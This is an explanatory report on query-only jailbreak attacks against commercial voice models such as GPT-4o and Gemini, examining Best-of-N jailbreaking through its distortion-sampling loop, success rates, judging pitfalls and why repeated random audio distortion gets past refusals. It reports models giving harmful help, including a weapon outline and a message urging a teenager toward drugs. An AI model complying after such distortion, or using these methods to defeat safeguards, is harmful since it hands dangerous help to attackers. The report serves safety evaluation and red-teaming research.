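# Query-only black-box attacks on commercial voice models such as GPT-4o and Gemini

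## What an attacker with only API access can send, see and measure

Developers of voice assistants such as ChatGPT Voice and Google's Gemini Live train the underlying models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give that help anyway. An attacker outside the company can't see inside the model, but can send audio through the API, the programming interface that paying developers use, then read the reply and try again. An attack that uses only this exchange is a query-only, or black-box, attack. The simplest version is Best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends many randomly varied recordings of one request until the model complies with one of them.

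The best-known results concern GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, both models from 2024, and both companies have since released newer voice models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), ChatGPT Voice began switching on July 8, 2026 to GPT-Live-1 for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini for everyone else. Developers got access to GPT-Live-1 on September 10 (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API*, 2026). Google introduced its two current voice models five days later (Ouyang and Jaganathan, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*, 2026). Li (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*, reported that the Extended Thinking version runs the voice chat in the Gemini app. For developers, Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* lists gemini-3.8-live and an older model, gemini-live-2.5-flash-native-audio.

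### Cascades and speech-native models

The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascade of three models. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote an answer to the transcript, and a third model read the answer aloud. A speech-native model takes in the audio directly. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024), the main study of query-only attacks on voice models, describes how open speech-native models usually work. An encoder turns the recording into a series of vectors, and an adapter maps those vectors into the space where the language model represents words. The language model then processes sound and text together. Other designs split the audio into segments and give each one a token from an enlarged vocabulary. OpenAI has not disclosed which approach GPT-4o uses.

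Cascades are slow and lose tone of voice at the transcription step. Their one safety advantage is that the whole request exists as text before the language model answers. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends this chained design to anyone who wants to store transcripts or run policy checks before the reply.

Cascades and speech-native models also fail differently. In *AudioJailbreak*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) used a speech synthesiser to read out jailbreaks that earlier researchers had written for text models. Most of the advanced ones still worked on cascades, as expected, since a cascade converts the speech back into the original text. Against speech-native models the average success rate was 9.1%, compared with 42.7% for the same kind of attack on text models. Tricks of wording are therefore much less effective on speech-native models, but these models are also exposed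 to attacks that change the sound itself.

GPT-Live converses natively in speech but passes harder questions to a separate text model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. That model receives only text and has its own safety training, so an attacker who wants detailed technical help may have to get past both models.

### Why one sentence has so many recordings

A spoken request can be made in what Hughes and colleagues call "effectively infinitely many" ways, while a typed sentence of a given length has a finite number of variants. Google's Live API accepts audio at 16,000 samples a second, and each sample can take any of 65,536 values, so a four-second question is a list of 64,000 numbers. Nearly all possible lists are noise, but a listener would recognise the same question in a vast number of them, because speakers differ in accent and pitch, rooms echo, and a radio may be playing next door. In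 a cascade, the transcriber reduces most of these recordings to the same line of text. A speech-native model also receives the differences between recordings, and developers can train it on only a sample of them.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by what the attacker changes. Semantic attacks change what the speaker says, for example by wrapping a request in a story. Acoustic attacks keep the intent but change the delivery, such as the accent or emotion. Signal attacks process the waveform, for example by altering the tempo or adding noise. An attacker who can only send recordings can use all three. The fourth category, embedding attacks, manipulates the model's internal representation of speech, and the paper's examples depend on knowledge of the model's components.

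### Three points of access

An attacker can reach a commercial voice model in three ways, and published studies have used all of them.

The simplest kind of access is an API that accepts a recording as part of an ordinary request and returns one reply. OpenAI still offers this for existing chat applications, according to its current documentation, *Audio and voice*. An attacker can use a short script to send such requests one after another. Hughes and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro this way, sending audio and receiving text. They turned off Google's optional safety filter, reasoning that someone intent on misusing the models would do the same.

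A real-time speech session keeps a connection open while audio streams in both directions. An attacker can automate these sessions too, but the service has to detect when the speaker has finished, and the exchange takes about as long as a conversation. Hughes and colleagues reached GPT-4o through OpenAI's version, the Realtime API, and graded the text returned with the synthetic speech. In their acknowledgements, they thank OpenAI staff for access and engineering support, so they had somewhat more help than an anonymous customer would. GPT-Live-1 and the Gemini Live models also use real-time sessions.

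The third route is the consumer app. Shen, Wu and colleagues had to use it for *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (2024) because, in May 2024, OpenAI offered GPT-4o's voice mode only inside ChatGPT. They played synthetic speech to a phone from a laptop about ten centimetres away.

Results from one route may not hold for another. With the optional filter off, an API test mainly measures the model's own tendency to refuse. An app test measures the whole product, which may include much more. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says that ChatGPT Voice now runs separate checks on both inputs and outputs during the conversation, and that the system can interrupt an answer, play a safety message or end the call. OpenAI can also act against the account. Feng and colleagues limited themselves to black-box access, but the ten models they ran were open, so their results are good evidence about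 the methods and weaker evidence about any commercial service.

### What stays hidden and what comes back

A query-only attacker lacks the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, so cannot compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the output. The attacker also cannot see token probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each next word was. These would show when the model had almost complied with a request it refused. The company's servers may also process the audio before the model receives it or screen the reply afterwards, and outsiders can only guess at those steps.

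The attacker receives text, speech, or both. GPT-Live-1 and the Gemini Live API can also return a transcript of the user's speech, which helps a tester tell whether the system refused a request or failed to understand the recording. The only other signals are error messages and dropped sessions. Some APIs let the caller adjust a few settings, including temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

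Researchers have used these replies to infer parts of the system they cannot see. Hughes and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o handled background music and noise poorly, and concluded that OpenAI was running voice activity detection, software that separates speech from other sound. Shen and colleagues found that most well-known text jailbreaks, read aloud, drew the same short refusal even when the attached question was what 1 + 1 equals. They suspected that a separate safeguard recognised the jailbreak text. In another of their trials, the app mistook a pause between sentences for the end of the turn and replied before the forbidden question arrived. Counting that reply as a refusal would wrongly attribute a timing error to safety training.

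Transfer attacks use more knowledge than query-only attacks, because the attacker optimises a recording on an open model, where gradients are available, and then uses it on the commercial one. Chen and colleagues' transfer attack on GPT-4o-Audio succeeded 13% to 34% of the time when they added their audio after another user's speech, but the model was robust when the attacker supplied the whole prompt.

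### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. Papers shorten it to ASR, which also stands for automatic speech recognition. The rate means little without the query budget, N, the maximum number of attempts allowed per request. It also depends on the judge, the model or person who decides whether a reply counts as harmful.

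For a single attempt per request, Feng and colleagues define the rate as the average of the judge's verdicts, with 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. Repeated attempts need one change. Let $J(x_i, y_{i,k})$ be the verdict on the reply to attempt $k$ at request $x_i$, in a test with $n$ requests. Then

$$\text{attack success rate}(N) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{1 \le k \le N} J(x_i, y_{i,k})$$

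Taking the maximum over N attempts counts one success the same as N successes. Suppose a tester tries each of five requests until it succeeds or reaches 100 attempts.

| Request | First success at attempt | Counts at N = 1 | Counts at N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | yes | yes |
| B | 7 | no | yes |
| C | 40 | no | yes |
| D | 93 | no | yes |
| E | none in 100 | no | no |
| **Attack success rate** | | **20%** | **80%** |

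The model is equally safe in both columns. The tester sent 241 recordings (1 + 7 + 40 + 93 + 100) and 4 of them worked, so fewer than 2% of attempts succeeded. Both this figure and the 80% are accurate, so a company and a critic could each quote the one that suits them. Luck also affects how many attempts a request needs, and request A might have needed twenty on another day. To reduce the effect of luck, Hughes and colleagues reshuffled their recorded attempts 100 times and reported the average.

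Large budgets also magnify the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a thousand, with independent errors, and the model never gave harmful help, the measured success rate would be 0.1% at a budget of 1, about 10% at 100, and above 99% at 7,200, the budget in the main audio experiments. Hughes and colleagues used the text version of GPT-4o with a standard grading prompt as their judge. They discarded very short replies and replies that merely restated the request, then reviewed every remaining flagged output by hand. A reply counted as a success if it gave information relevant to the request, even if incomplete, which is a fairly generous standard for the attacker. The review also introduced a smaller error that could undercount successes, because the run on a request had already stopped by the time a person overturned the verdict, which ruled out later attempts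 that might have worked.

Both the grading prompt and the requests came from *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark that Mantas Mazeika and colleagues built because earlier studies had used incompatible tests. Its first release compared 18 attack methods on 33 language models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), the benchmark sorts harmful behaviours by subject, such as cybercrime or misinformation, and by form. "Standard" behaviours are plain requests, "contextual" ones come with a surrounding situation, and copyright and multimodal inputs have separate groups. Hughes and colleagues had people read aloud the 159 standard requests in the test set. These requests use no story or disguise, so a success on them doesn't depend on clever wording. Each request accounts for about 0.6 percentage points of the final rate. The results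 give little evidence of how a model handles a long conversation that gradually turns harmful.

### The first spoken jailbreaks of GPT-4o

Shen and colleagues' work in May 2024 was much smaller and almost entirely manual. They chose 30 questions, five from each of six areas that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and two of the authors labelled every answer. The model gave a forbidden answer 23% of the time when asked outright. Five text jailbreaks that had worked well on earlier models lowered the rate to 3% when read aloud. They took almost three minutes to speak on average, and also ran into the suspected safeguard. The researchers then wrote three short spoken fictions, each with a setting, a character for the assistant and a plot that contained the question, and the average success rate rose to 78%.

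The paper presents this as a rise from 3% to 78%, but the plain questions are a fairer baseline, which makes it a rise from 23% to 78%. The 78% is an average over the three stories. Repeated-sampling studies would count a question as broken if any of the three stories worked, and by that count the paper's figures imply that at least 25 of the 30 questions, or 83%, were broken.

A bigger doubt is whether the test reached the speech-native GPT-4o, which Shen and colleagues describe as their target. OpenAI began giving Advanced Voice Mode to a small group of subscribers only at the end of July 2024, so in May the app was probably still a cascade with GPT-4o as its text model. Three synthetic voices produced identical success rates in all six areas, which fits a cascade, where a transcriber removes the voice before the language model receives the question. The study is still good evidence that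 spoken storytelling could get round GPT-4o's refusals, but it is poor evidence about sensitivity to sound. Researchers could test that at scale only once they had programmatic access to the speech-native model.

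## Repeated sampling of randomly distorted speech

Hughes and colleagues discovered Best-of-N jailbreaking in 2024 while looking for weaknesses in voice models. Changing one property of a spoken request, such as its speed, rarely got past a refusal, but sending thousands of random combinations of changes eventually worked for most requests. The same approach also worked on typed text and pictures of text.

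### The loop

The attacker starts with a recording of someone making a harmful request in plain words. A short program then repeats four steps:

1. Draw six random numbers, one for each kind of distortion: speed, pitch, volume, background speech, background noise and background music.
2. Apply all six distortions to the original recording.
3. Send the result to the model and save the reply.
4. Ask a judge whether the reply is harmful. Stop if it is, or if the query budget has run out. Otherwise go back to step 1.

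In symbols, let $x$ be the original recording and let $T_{\theta}(x)$ be the version that six numbers, $\theta$, produce. Attempt $k$ is then

$$\theta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad y_k \sim M\big(T_{\theta_k}(x)\big), \qquad \text{stop if } J(x, y_k) = 1 \text{ or } k = N$$

where $M$ is the model, $y_k$ is its reply and $J$ is the judge's verdict. The first expression means that each of the six numbers comes from its own bell curve, so moderate distortions are more common than extreme ones. The attacker chooses $\sigma$, which sets how widely the numbers spread. The second expression is also random, because at temperature 1 the model can answer the same recording differently each time. Every attempt therefore involves two pieces of luck, one in the sound and one in the reply.

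The program distorts the original recording anew on each attempt, without using the replies to earlier attempts. This makes the method easy to build and suits it to commercial APIs, where a refusal gives little sign of how close the model came to complying. It also wastes queries, because some distortions make the words too hard to follow. When Hughes and colleagues tested speed separately, the success rate fell almost to zero once the speech became too fast to understand.

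The background sounds in every attempt came from the same three recordings and differed only in loudness. Six numbers could therefore describe any attempt, which made it easier to look for patterns in the successes. But the test covered only a small part of the background sound a real attacker could use.

The models identify some of these changes more reliably than others. Hughes and colleagues played clips to GPT-4o and Gemini and asked how the clips differed. Both models recognised changes in speed and the presence of background speech. They identified changes in pitch about half the time, and often described clips at different volumes as identical. Gemini also recognised background music, while GPT-4o reported a change but misidentified it. A change may still affect a model's response even if the model can't describe it, so these answers don't show which distortions matter.

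### The 2024 audio experiment

For the main test, Hughes and colleagues made up to 7,200 attempts at each of the 159 spoken HarmBench requests, or about 1.1 million per model if every attempt failed. They set the temperature to 1 and capped replies at 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words. They ran the attack on Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o's Realtime API and DiVA, an open speech-native model built on Meta's Llama 3 8B.

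The table gives the attack success rate for speech beside the rates for the other two media, all at 7,200 attempts.

| Model | Speech | Typed text | Text in a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 87% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59% | 48% | 25% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 61% | 46% |
| DiVA | 87% | not tested | not tested |

Speech attacks were the most effective on both Gemini models, but typed text was more effective than speech on GPT-4o. The comparison is approximate because each medium needs its own distortions. The text attack, for example, scrambles letters and changes capitals. The GPT-4o tests also used different services for speech and text, so they may not have tested the same model.

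Success was still rising at 7,200 attempts, roughly along a power law. Adding a spoken preamble to each request raised the Gemini rates further.

The GPT-4o figure is less certain than the others. Hughes and colleagues give it as 71% in their results and 72% in their introduction, probably because of rounding. The number of requests behind it is a bigger problem, because rate limits restricted their GPT-4o audio results to 74 of the 159 requests, according to a footnote in their appendix. The footnote accompanies the tests of single distortions, but its wording is general enough to cover the main result too.

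If the requests were a random sample from a larger pool, a rate of 71% would have a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 159 requests and 10 points with 74. The paper's error bars don't include this uncertainty, because they show only how much the result varies with the random order of attempts. With either number of requests, GPT-4o gave harmful help on most of those tested.

### Which part of the method does the work

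A high success rate after 7,200 attempts might be due entirely to one distortion, or the model might eventually comply with an undistorted recording too. Hughes and colleagues ran controls for both possibilities.

They first applied one distortion at a time to requests in a synthetic voice. Across all the models and a wide range of settings, no single distortion raised the success rate by more than about 5 percentage points. They suggest that developers already train voice models on such ordinary variation. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025) independently tested GPT-4o's audio model and found that edits such as changes in speed, tone or background noise raised the success rate by less than 1.7 points. The researchers kept this test small because of the cost.

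Those 5 points can't be fairly compared with the 71% from the main experiment, because the single-distortion tests didn't give each request thousands of chances. A better comparison is with one random combination, tried once per request. Hughes and colleagues tried each of 480 combinations on every request, using the two Gemini models, and none worked on more than 4% of the requests. They also built combinations by hand from the most promising settings for each distortion, and the best of these reached 5% on Gemini Flash and 8% on Gemini Pro. The high final rates therefore came from trying many different combinations on each request, rather than from finding one effective combination that an attacker could reuse.

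The second control was to resend the undistorted recording 500 times at temperature 1. After the same number of attempts, random distortion had succeeded on 3 times as many requests for GPT-4o and 4.75 times as many for Gemini Pro. Distortion can't have succeeded on more requests after 500 attempts than after 7,200, so resending the undistorted recording can have succeeded on at most about 24% of requests for GPT-4o and 12% for Gemini Pro.

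Hughes and colleagues also tested Gemini Flash by distorting a recording once and resending it up to 480 times. The success rate kept rising, but much more slowly than with a new distortion each time. It rose because the model doesn't always give the same reply to the same recording. Recordings that had succeeded once worked again only about 15% of the time on average. In the same set of tests, varying six properties worked better than varying four. A moderate spread of distortions worked better than a narrower or wider one, perhaps because small changes add little variety and large ones make the words harder to understand.

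Reducing the randomness of the replies weakened the attack but did not stop it. Hughes and colleagues repeated the audio test with 1,200 attempts per request at temperature 0, where a model nearly always chooses the most likely next word, so most of the remaining variation comes from the sound. Success fell more than it did for text or images. They suspect that the voice services filter incoming audio heavily, which would remove some of the distortion and make success depend more on randomness in the reply.

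Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026), in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, tried much simpler sounds. They combined written jailbreaks with a clip of silence or Gaussian noise, a random hiss, to try to distract the model. The noise made Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, more likely to comply, and longer clips worked better. Neither silence nor noise had any effect on Gemini.

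Krishnan and colleagues describe these early experiments informally and give no success rates or Gemini version. The harmful request was in the text, whereas Best-of-N distorts the spoken request itself, so the experiments don't test Best-of-N. They do suggest that adding just any sound to the input won't weaken Gemini's refusals.

### Partial answers and false alarms

Hughes and colleagues counted incomplete answers as successes because someone could misuse even a small piece of harmful information. They add that most successful replies were "comprehensive and egregious".

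For the audio tests, the limit on reply length casts doubt on that description. Replies had to be longer than 50 words to count as successes, and the cap stopped the model at roughly 150. That is enough for a complete piece of propaganda, but rarely for full technical instructions. One published success, from Gemini 1.5 Pro, starts with a general outline of how to make a weapon and ends with an apology and a refusal. The model clearly failed to refuse at the start, but the attack success rate doesn't measure whether the outline would have helped anyone.

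The rate also weights every request equally. The published audio successes include the weapon outline and a message encouraging a teenager to take drugs, and each counts as one request out of 159. Someone worried mainly about weapons would need the results for weapons requests alone, which could differ substantially from the overall rate.

False alarms still occurred, at rates of 2% for GPT-4o's audio replies, 14% for Gemini Flash and 11% for Gemini Pro. Gemini often asked a clarifying question without giving any harmful information, and the judge counted that as compliance. Gemini sometimes captioned or transcribed the recording instead, occasionally in Filipino. Other replies were stories that contained no usable information.

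These mistakes don't inflate the published rates, because the reviewers removed them. They probably make the rates a little too low, because a false alarm ended the run on a request early, whereas a real attacker would see that the reply was useless and carry on. If each false alarm stopped a different request, and all of those requests would have succeeded eventually, the true rates at 7,200 attempts would be about 83% for Gemini Flash, 66% for Gemini Pro and 72% for GPT-4o. These are upper limits, since some of the requests might never have succeeded.

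The human review therefore shows that the successes weren't just errors by the automatic judge. But the reviewers applied the same standard as the judge, so their review can't show whether that standard was too generous.

### Google's optional filter

The Gemini results are also limited because Google's optional safety filter was off. Hughes and colleagues argue that an attacker would turn it off too. This is a good argument when the attacker has API access, because the filter does little to stop a customer who can turn it off.

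The argument doesn't apply to people who use a finished product, because a company that builds a voice assistant on Gemini can leave the filter on, and its users can't remove it. It is unknown how much the filter would have reduced the 59% and 71% rates. The rates also can't be used to rank Google against OpenAI, because the researchers removed Google's filter and tested OpenAI's system through a different kind of service.

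### Later tests

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, tested the same six distortions on 12 models with far fewer samples per request. They used a speech synthesiser to read 246 harmful requests and made 600 distorted versions of each. Their commercial models were a December 2024 preview of GPT-4o's audio model and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave harmful replies to 3.3% and 5.7% of the spoken requests with no attack. Both resisted a fixed set of 18 audio edits well, but under Best-of-N, Peng and colleagues report, both "often fail to maintain safety".

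The open models in the same study show how far the attack can raise the success rate:

| Open model | No attack | 18 fixed edits | Best-of-N, 600 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 20.7% | 69.5% | 81.3% |
| Spirit LM | 27.2% | 91.1% | 91.5% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 26.4% | 61.0% | 89.0% |
| SALMONN | 38.6% | 92.3% | 98.8% |

These models were easy to attack. On Spirit LM, 582 additional attempts gained almost nothing over the fixed edits, although the two attacks aren't directly comparable because they use different distortions. Peng and colleagues set every model to choose the most likely next word, which removed most of the randomness from its replies. The successes are therefore good evidence that distortion alone can change a model's answer.

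A later test that used about as many samples as the original found a much lower success rate for GPT-4o. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (Qian and Li, 2026) mainly studies how tone of voice affects refusals, but it includes Best-of-N for comparison. Best-of-N succeeded on 41.0% of requests to Qwen2-Audio but only 13.2% of requests to GPT-4o.

| | Hughes and colleagues | Qian and Li |
|---|---|---|
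| GPT-4o service | Realtime API | gpt-4o-audio-preview |
| Requests | 159, or possibly 74 | 95 in the main comparison |
| Attempts per request | up to 7,200 | about 7,000 |
| Who judged | GPT-4o, then people | two of three automatic judges had to agree |
| Minimum length | more than 50 words | more than 50 tokens besides any refusal |
| **Attack success rate** | **71%** | **13.2%** |

Qian and Li attribute the difference to stricter judging, but that is unlikely to explain all of it. To lower the rate from 71% to 13.2%, their judges would have had to reject about four in five of the successes that human reviewers accepted. The length requirements don't explain this, because 50 tokens is usually fewer than 50 words. A stricter standard for incomplete answers could explain some of it. The two teams also used different services and sets of requests, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

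Qian and Li give the lower figure only as a percentage, and 13.2% doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 95 requests, since twelve would be 12.6% and thirteen would be 13.7%. They may have used a different number of requests or averaged several runs. Grading a single set of replies by both standards would show how much of the gap comes from judging. For now, the original 71% is evidence that the attack worked on GPT-4o in 2024, but it isn't a dependable estimate of how often it works on GPT-4o in general.

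In 2026, Feng and colleagues tested a similar attack on ten open models, adding echo and other audio processing. It raised the average success rate from 7.1% to 22.3%. This supports the finding that repeated distortion helps, though the rate is well below those in the original experiment. Varying the speaker's voice, language and emotion had a success rate of 45.8%.

Evidence about newer commercial models is mostly indirect. *AHELM* (2025), a broad benchmark for audio models, includes a test based on the spoken jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had published for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 53.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.9%, compared with 51.1% and 31.7% for the versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash that Hughes and colleagues had attacked. On this measure, the newer Gemini models were no clear improvement. Two previews of GPT-4o's audio model refused at least 97.8% of the time.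 *AHELM* suggests that OpenAI may have fixed this weakness after the jailbreaks became public, in which case the high refusal rate would be little evidence of how the models handle other attacks.

A model's responses to a fixed set of prompts can't be used to predict how it would respond to thousands of distorted versions of one request. There appear to be no published Best-of-N results for GPT-Live-1 or either Gemini 3.8 Live model. The newest commercial voice models with published results seem to be Gemini 2.0 Flash and the previews of GPT-4o's audio model.

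## Why random distortion gets past refusals

Random distortion gets past most refusals if the attacker makes enough attempts, and there are two possible explanations. Certain distortions might reliably disable refusal, and the attacker keeps trying until they find one. Or many distorted recordings might each have a small chance of getting a harmful reply, so that repeated attempts eventually succeed. A developer could train a model to resist a few specific distortions, but if the second explanation is right, they would have to lower the chance of a harmful reply for every possible recording.

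### What each explanation predicts

Let $p_\theta$ be the chance that a recording with distortion $\theta$ gets a harmful reply each time someone sends it. An attacker who changes the distortion on every attempt learns only the average of these chances. Resending a successful recording reveals more. Recordings with a high $p_\theta$ are more likely to succeed in the first place, so the expected chance that a successful one works again is

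$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_\theta^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p_\theta]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all distortions. The table applies this to three imaginary models.

| Imaginary model | Recordings that can succeed | How often those succeed | New recordings that succeed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few keys | 1 in 100 | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| A mixture | 1 in 15 | 15% | 1% | 15% |
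| Luck in the reply only | all | 1% | 1% | 1% |

New recordings can't distinguish these models, because with each one, 100 new recordings would have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful reply. On GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, distortion succeeded on at least three times as many requests as resending the plain recording, so random variation in the replies can't be the whole explanation for either.

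A key should also survive small changes to the recording, and a classifier should be able to recognise it from the six numbers that define the distortion. The most useful keys would work on many different requests. Hughes and colleagues tested all three predictions, mostly on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

### Resending a successful recording

When each successful recording was resent to Gemini Flash 200 times at temperature 1, it drew a harmful reply 15% of the time on average, but the median was only about 2%. A typical successful recording was therefore still very unlikely to get a harmful reply, and its original success was mostly luck.

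A minority of recordings worked much more often than the rest. The overall average was 15%, so if half of the recordings worked no more than 2% of the time, the other half must have averaged at least 28%. Some of these may have come close to working consistently.

New distortions succeeded less often than resent ones. Hughes and colleagues tested 480 distortions on all 159 requests, which took 76,320 recordings, and analyzed 902 successes. If those were all the successes against one model, about 1.2% of the recordings worked. Easy requests account for part of the gap between 1.2% and the 15% for resent recordings, because they supply a large share of the successes and would also do well when resent.

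Successful attacks in other media were more reliable, at about 30% for typed text and 25% for text in pictures.

### Small changes to the recording

The researchers then changed the successful recordings slightly and measured their reliability again.

| Change | Reliability |
|---|---|
| None | 14.57% |
| Same distortion applied afresh, with no audible difference | 9.66% |
| "Please" and "thanks" added | 2.45% |
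| Speech made 10% faster before distortion | about 1.5% |

The result in the second row is possible because the speed-changing software is slightly random. Applying the same distortion twice produced two files that sounded identical, but more than half of the waveform's samples differed slightly. These differences reduced reliability by a third.

Changing the recordings' speed by 10% removed nine-tenths of their advantage and left them little better than new distortions. The requests were the same before and after the change, so easy requests can't explain the difference. The exact recording clearly matters. If the recordings had worked by making the voice sound a certain way, more of their advantage should have survived a change that a listener would barely notice.

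Hughes and colleagues suggest that this brittleness would make it hard to improve a recording step by step, and their own attempts to optimise distortions failed. The averages show that small changes usually hurt, but an optimiser needs only a few that help, so step-by-step improvement may still be possible.

### One distortion, many requests

The best of the 480 distortions worked on no more than 4% of the requests, which is roughly what luck alone would produce. If the 902 successes came from one model, each distortion worked on about two requests on average. Even if all the distortions were equally good, the best one would probably have worked on six or seven of the 159 requests, or about 4%.

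The test therefore gives no evidence that any distortion worked especially well across requests. A distortion could still work especially well on one particular request. To check, the researchers grouped successful distortions by similarity and looked for a link between these groups and topics such as hacking. They found none.

### Predicting which recordings succeed

If successful distortions had something in common, a classifier should be able to pick them out. Hughes and colleagues built a set of 1,804 recordings, with equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful ones for each request. They trained standard classifiers on 70% of the set and tested them on the rest. The classifiers received the six distortion numbers and a numerical summary of the original, undistorted recording.

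They measured the classifier's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen successful recording higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. The classifier scored 0.65 with all the information and 0.68 without the summary of the original recording, so even the better version ranked about one pair in three incorrectly.

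The summary could hardly have helped, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of successes and failures for each request. The six distortion numbers did help, since the score of 0.68 on about 540 test recordings is well above guessing, even with a margin of error of roughly 0.05. One mundane explanation is that the classifier learned to recognise distortions that made the words too hard to follow.

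The low score also has a cause unrelated to the distortions. The researchers labelled each recording after a single attempt, and a recording that works 2% of the time will be labelled "unsuccessful" 49 times out of 50. Even a classifier given every recording's exact chance of success would predict many of these labels wrongly. A fairer test would be to resend each recording many times and predict how often it works.

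Two other searches for patterns found little. The researchers ran the distorted recordings through the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, but its outputs didn't separate the successful recordings from the rest. They also asked Gemini Flash to describe both sets. It more often described the successful recordings as "robotic" and monotone, with no background noise, and its descriptions of the others varied more. This is weak evidence, because another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picked out these differences after being asked to find some.

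### Temperature

At temperature 1, a model picks each word in proportion to its probability, so an unlikely harmful reply sometimes appears. At temperature 0, repeated attempts differ mainly because the input differs. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend counting the distinct replies in such tests, after finding that a hundred of their own attempts were the same attempt repeated.

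Tests on text models most clearly separate the effect of varying the input from the effect of random replies. When Hughes and colleagues resent plain typed requests 500 times at temperature 0, the success rate stayed flat for every model except Gemini Pro. Distorted text still worked well at temperature 0, though its success rate was lower than at temperature 1, by amounts ranging from 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus to 27.7 points for Gemini Pro. Varying the input was therefore enough to get past refusals in most of the text models, and random replies raised the success rate further.

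They also took typed prompts that had already succeeded and resent each one 100 times. At temperature 0, most prompts worked either almost every time or almost never. The success rates the paper reports for six models average 33% at temperature 0 and 29% at temperature 1, although a caption gives 47% and 32%. For perhaps a third of the successful prompts, then, the harmful reply was the model's most likely answer, and success depended much less on chance.

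Refusals can also vary when the request is not distorted. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open text models, five times each at every temperature. A judge labeled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. At temperature 1, the label varied for 13% to 24% of the requests, depending on the model. At temperature 0, it varied for 5% to 12%, partly because the judge was inconsistent. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and the main Best-of-N tests did not include them. Random variation in replies probably matters less for requests that are plainly dangerous.

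Lowering the temperature weakened the audio attack more than the text attack, and Hughes and colleagues suspect this is because incoming sound is filtered. Heavy filtering would make many different recordings reach the model in nearly the same form, so at temperature 0 they would all get the same refusal. At temperature 1, random sampling could still produce an answer instead of a refusal. GPT-4o's difficulty with background noise fits this idea, but nobody outside the companies has observed such filtering directly.

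At least two other explanations are possible. The audio test allowed 1,200 attempts per request and the text test 10,000, so the text attack had more chances to catch up at temperature 0. Distorting speech may also change a model's output probabilities less than scrambling letters does. If so, few recordings would make a harmful reply the most likely one, and temperature 0 would remove most of the successes even without a filter. Researchers could separate these explanations by running both attacks locally on an open speech-native model, with the same number of attempts and no filter.

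Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, combines the two kinds of luck in one formula. The chance that a varied prompt gets a harmful reply is

$$p = \min\left(1,\ e^{-\alpha - \eta/T}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the baseline safety of the request, $\eta$ is a barrier that changes at random with each variation, and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2. When the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5, a variation with a barrier of 2 goes from a 1.8% chance of success to 0.25%. One with a barrier of 0.1 only goes from 12% to 11%. Lowering the temperature therefore removes most of the unlikely successes but leaves the best variations nearly as dangerous.

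Biroli fitted this formula to five open text models, using up to 100 variations of each request, and then used it to predict the success rate at 10,000 variations. Most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the words, which an API customer can't do, but scrambling characters gave similar results. The formula can't be right at temperature 0, where it would make almost every success impossible. It is useful here mainly because it shows that keys and lotteries are extremes of the same process. If the barriers vary a lot, a few inputs will work fairly reliably and most will succeed only by luck, which is roughly the pattern in the audio tests.

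### Some requests are harder than others

Biroli's formula gives each request its own level of safety, and the audio and text results support this. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one needed, then compared the rankings for different text models. The correlations were typically between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Repeated runs on one model, GPT-4o mini, gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, so rankings from different models were almost as similar as rankings from the same model.

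For speech, the researchers compared the share of the 480 distortions that worked on each request. The correlation between Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro was 0.58 for human recordings and ranged from 0.65 to 1.00 for five synthetic voices. The 1.00 may mean that very few requests succeeded in that voice, since perfect agreement between two models is implausible. Rankings for text, pictures and speech also agreed moderately well, so part of the difficulty comes from the request itself rather than how it sounds.

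Some of the models' agreement on which requests are hard may come from the judge. It applied the same standard to every model and counted any relevant information as a success, so a broad request would be easier to satisfy than one for a precise recipe. But the judge can't explain all of the agreement. Under the same judge, a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's processing when it begins to produce harmful content, had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the other models, because its developers had changed which requests were hard.

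The number of attempts was much less predictable than the ranking. For a single request, it could vary by several orders of magnitude between models and runs.

### Structure the tests could have missed
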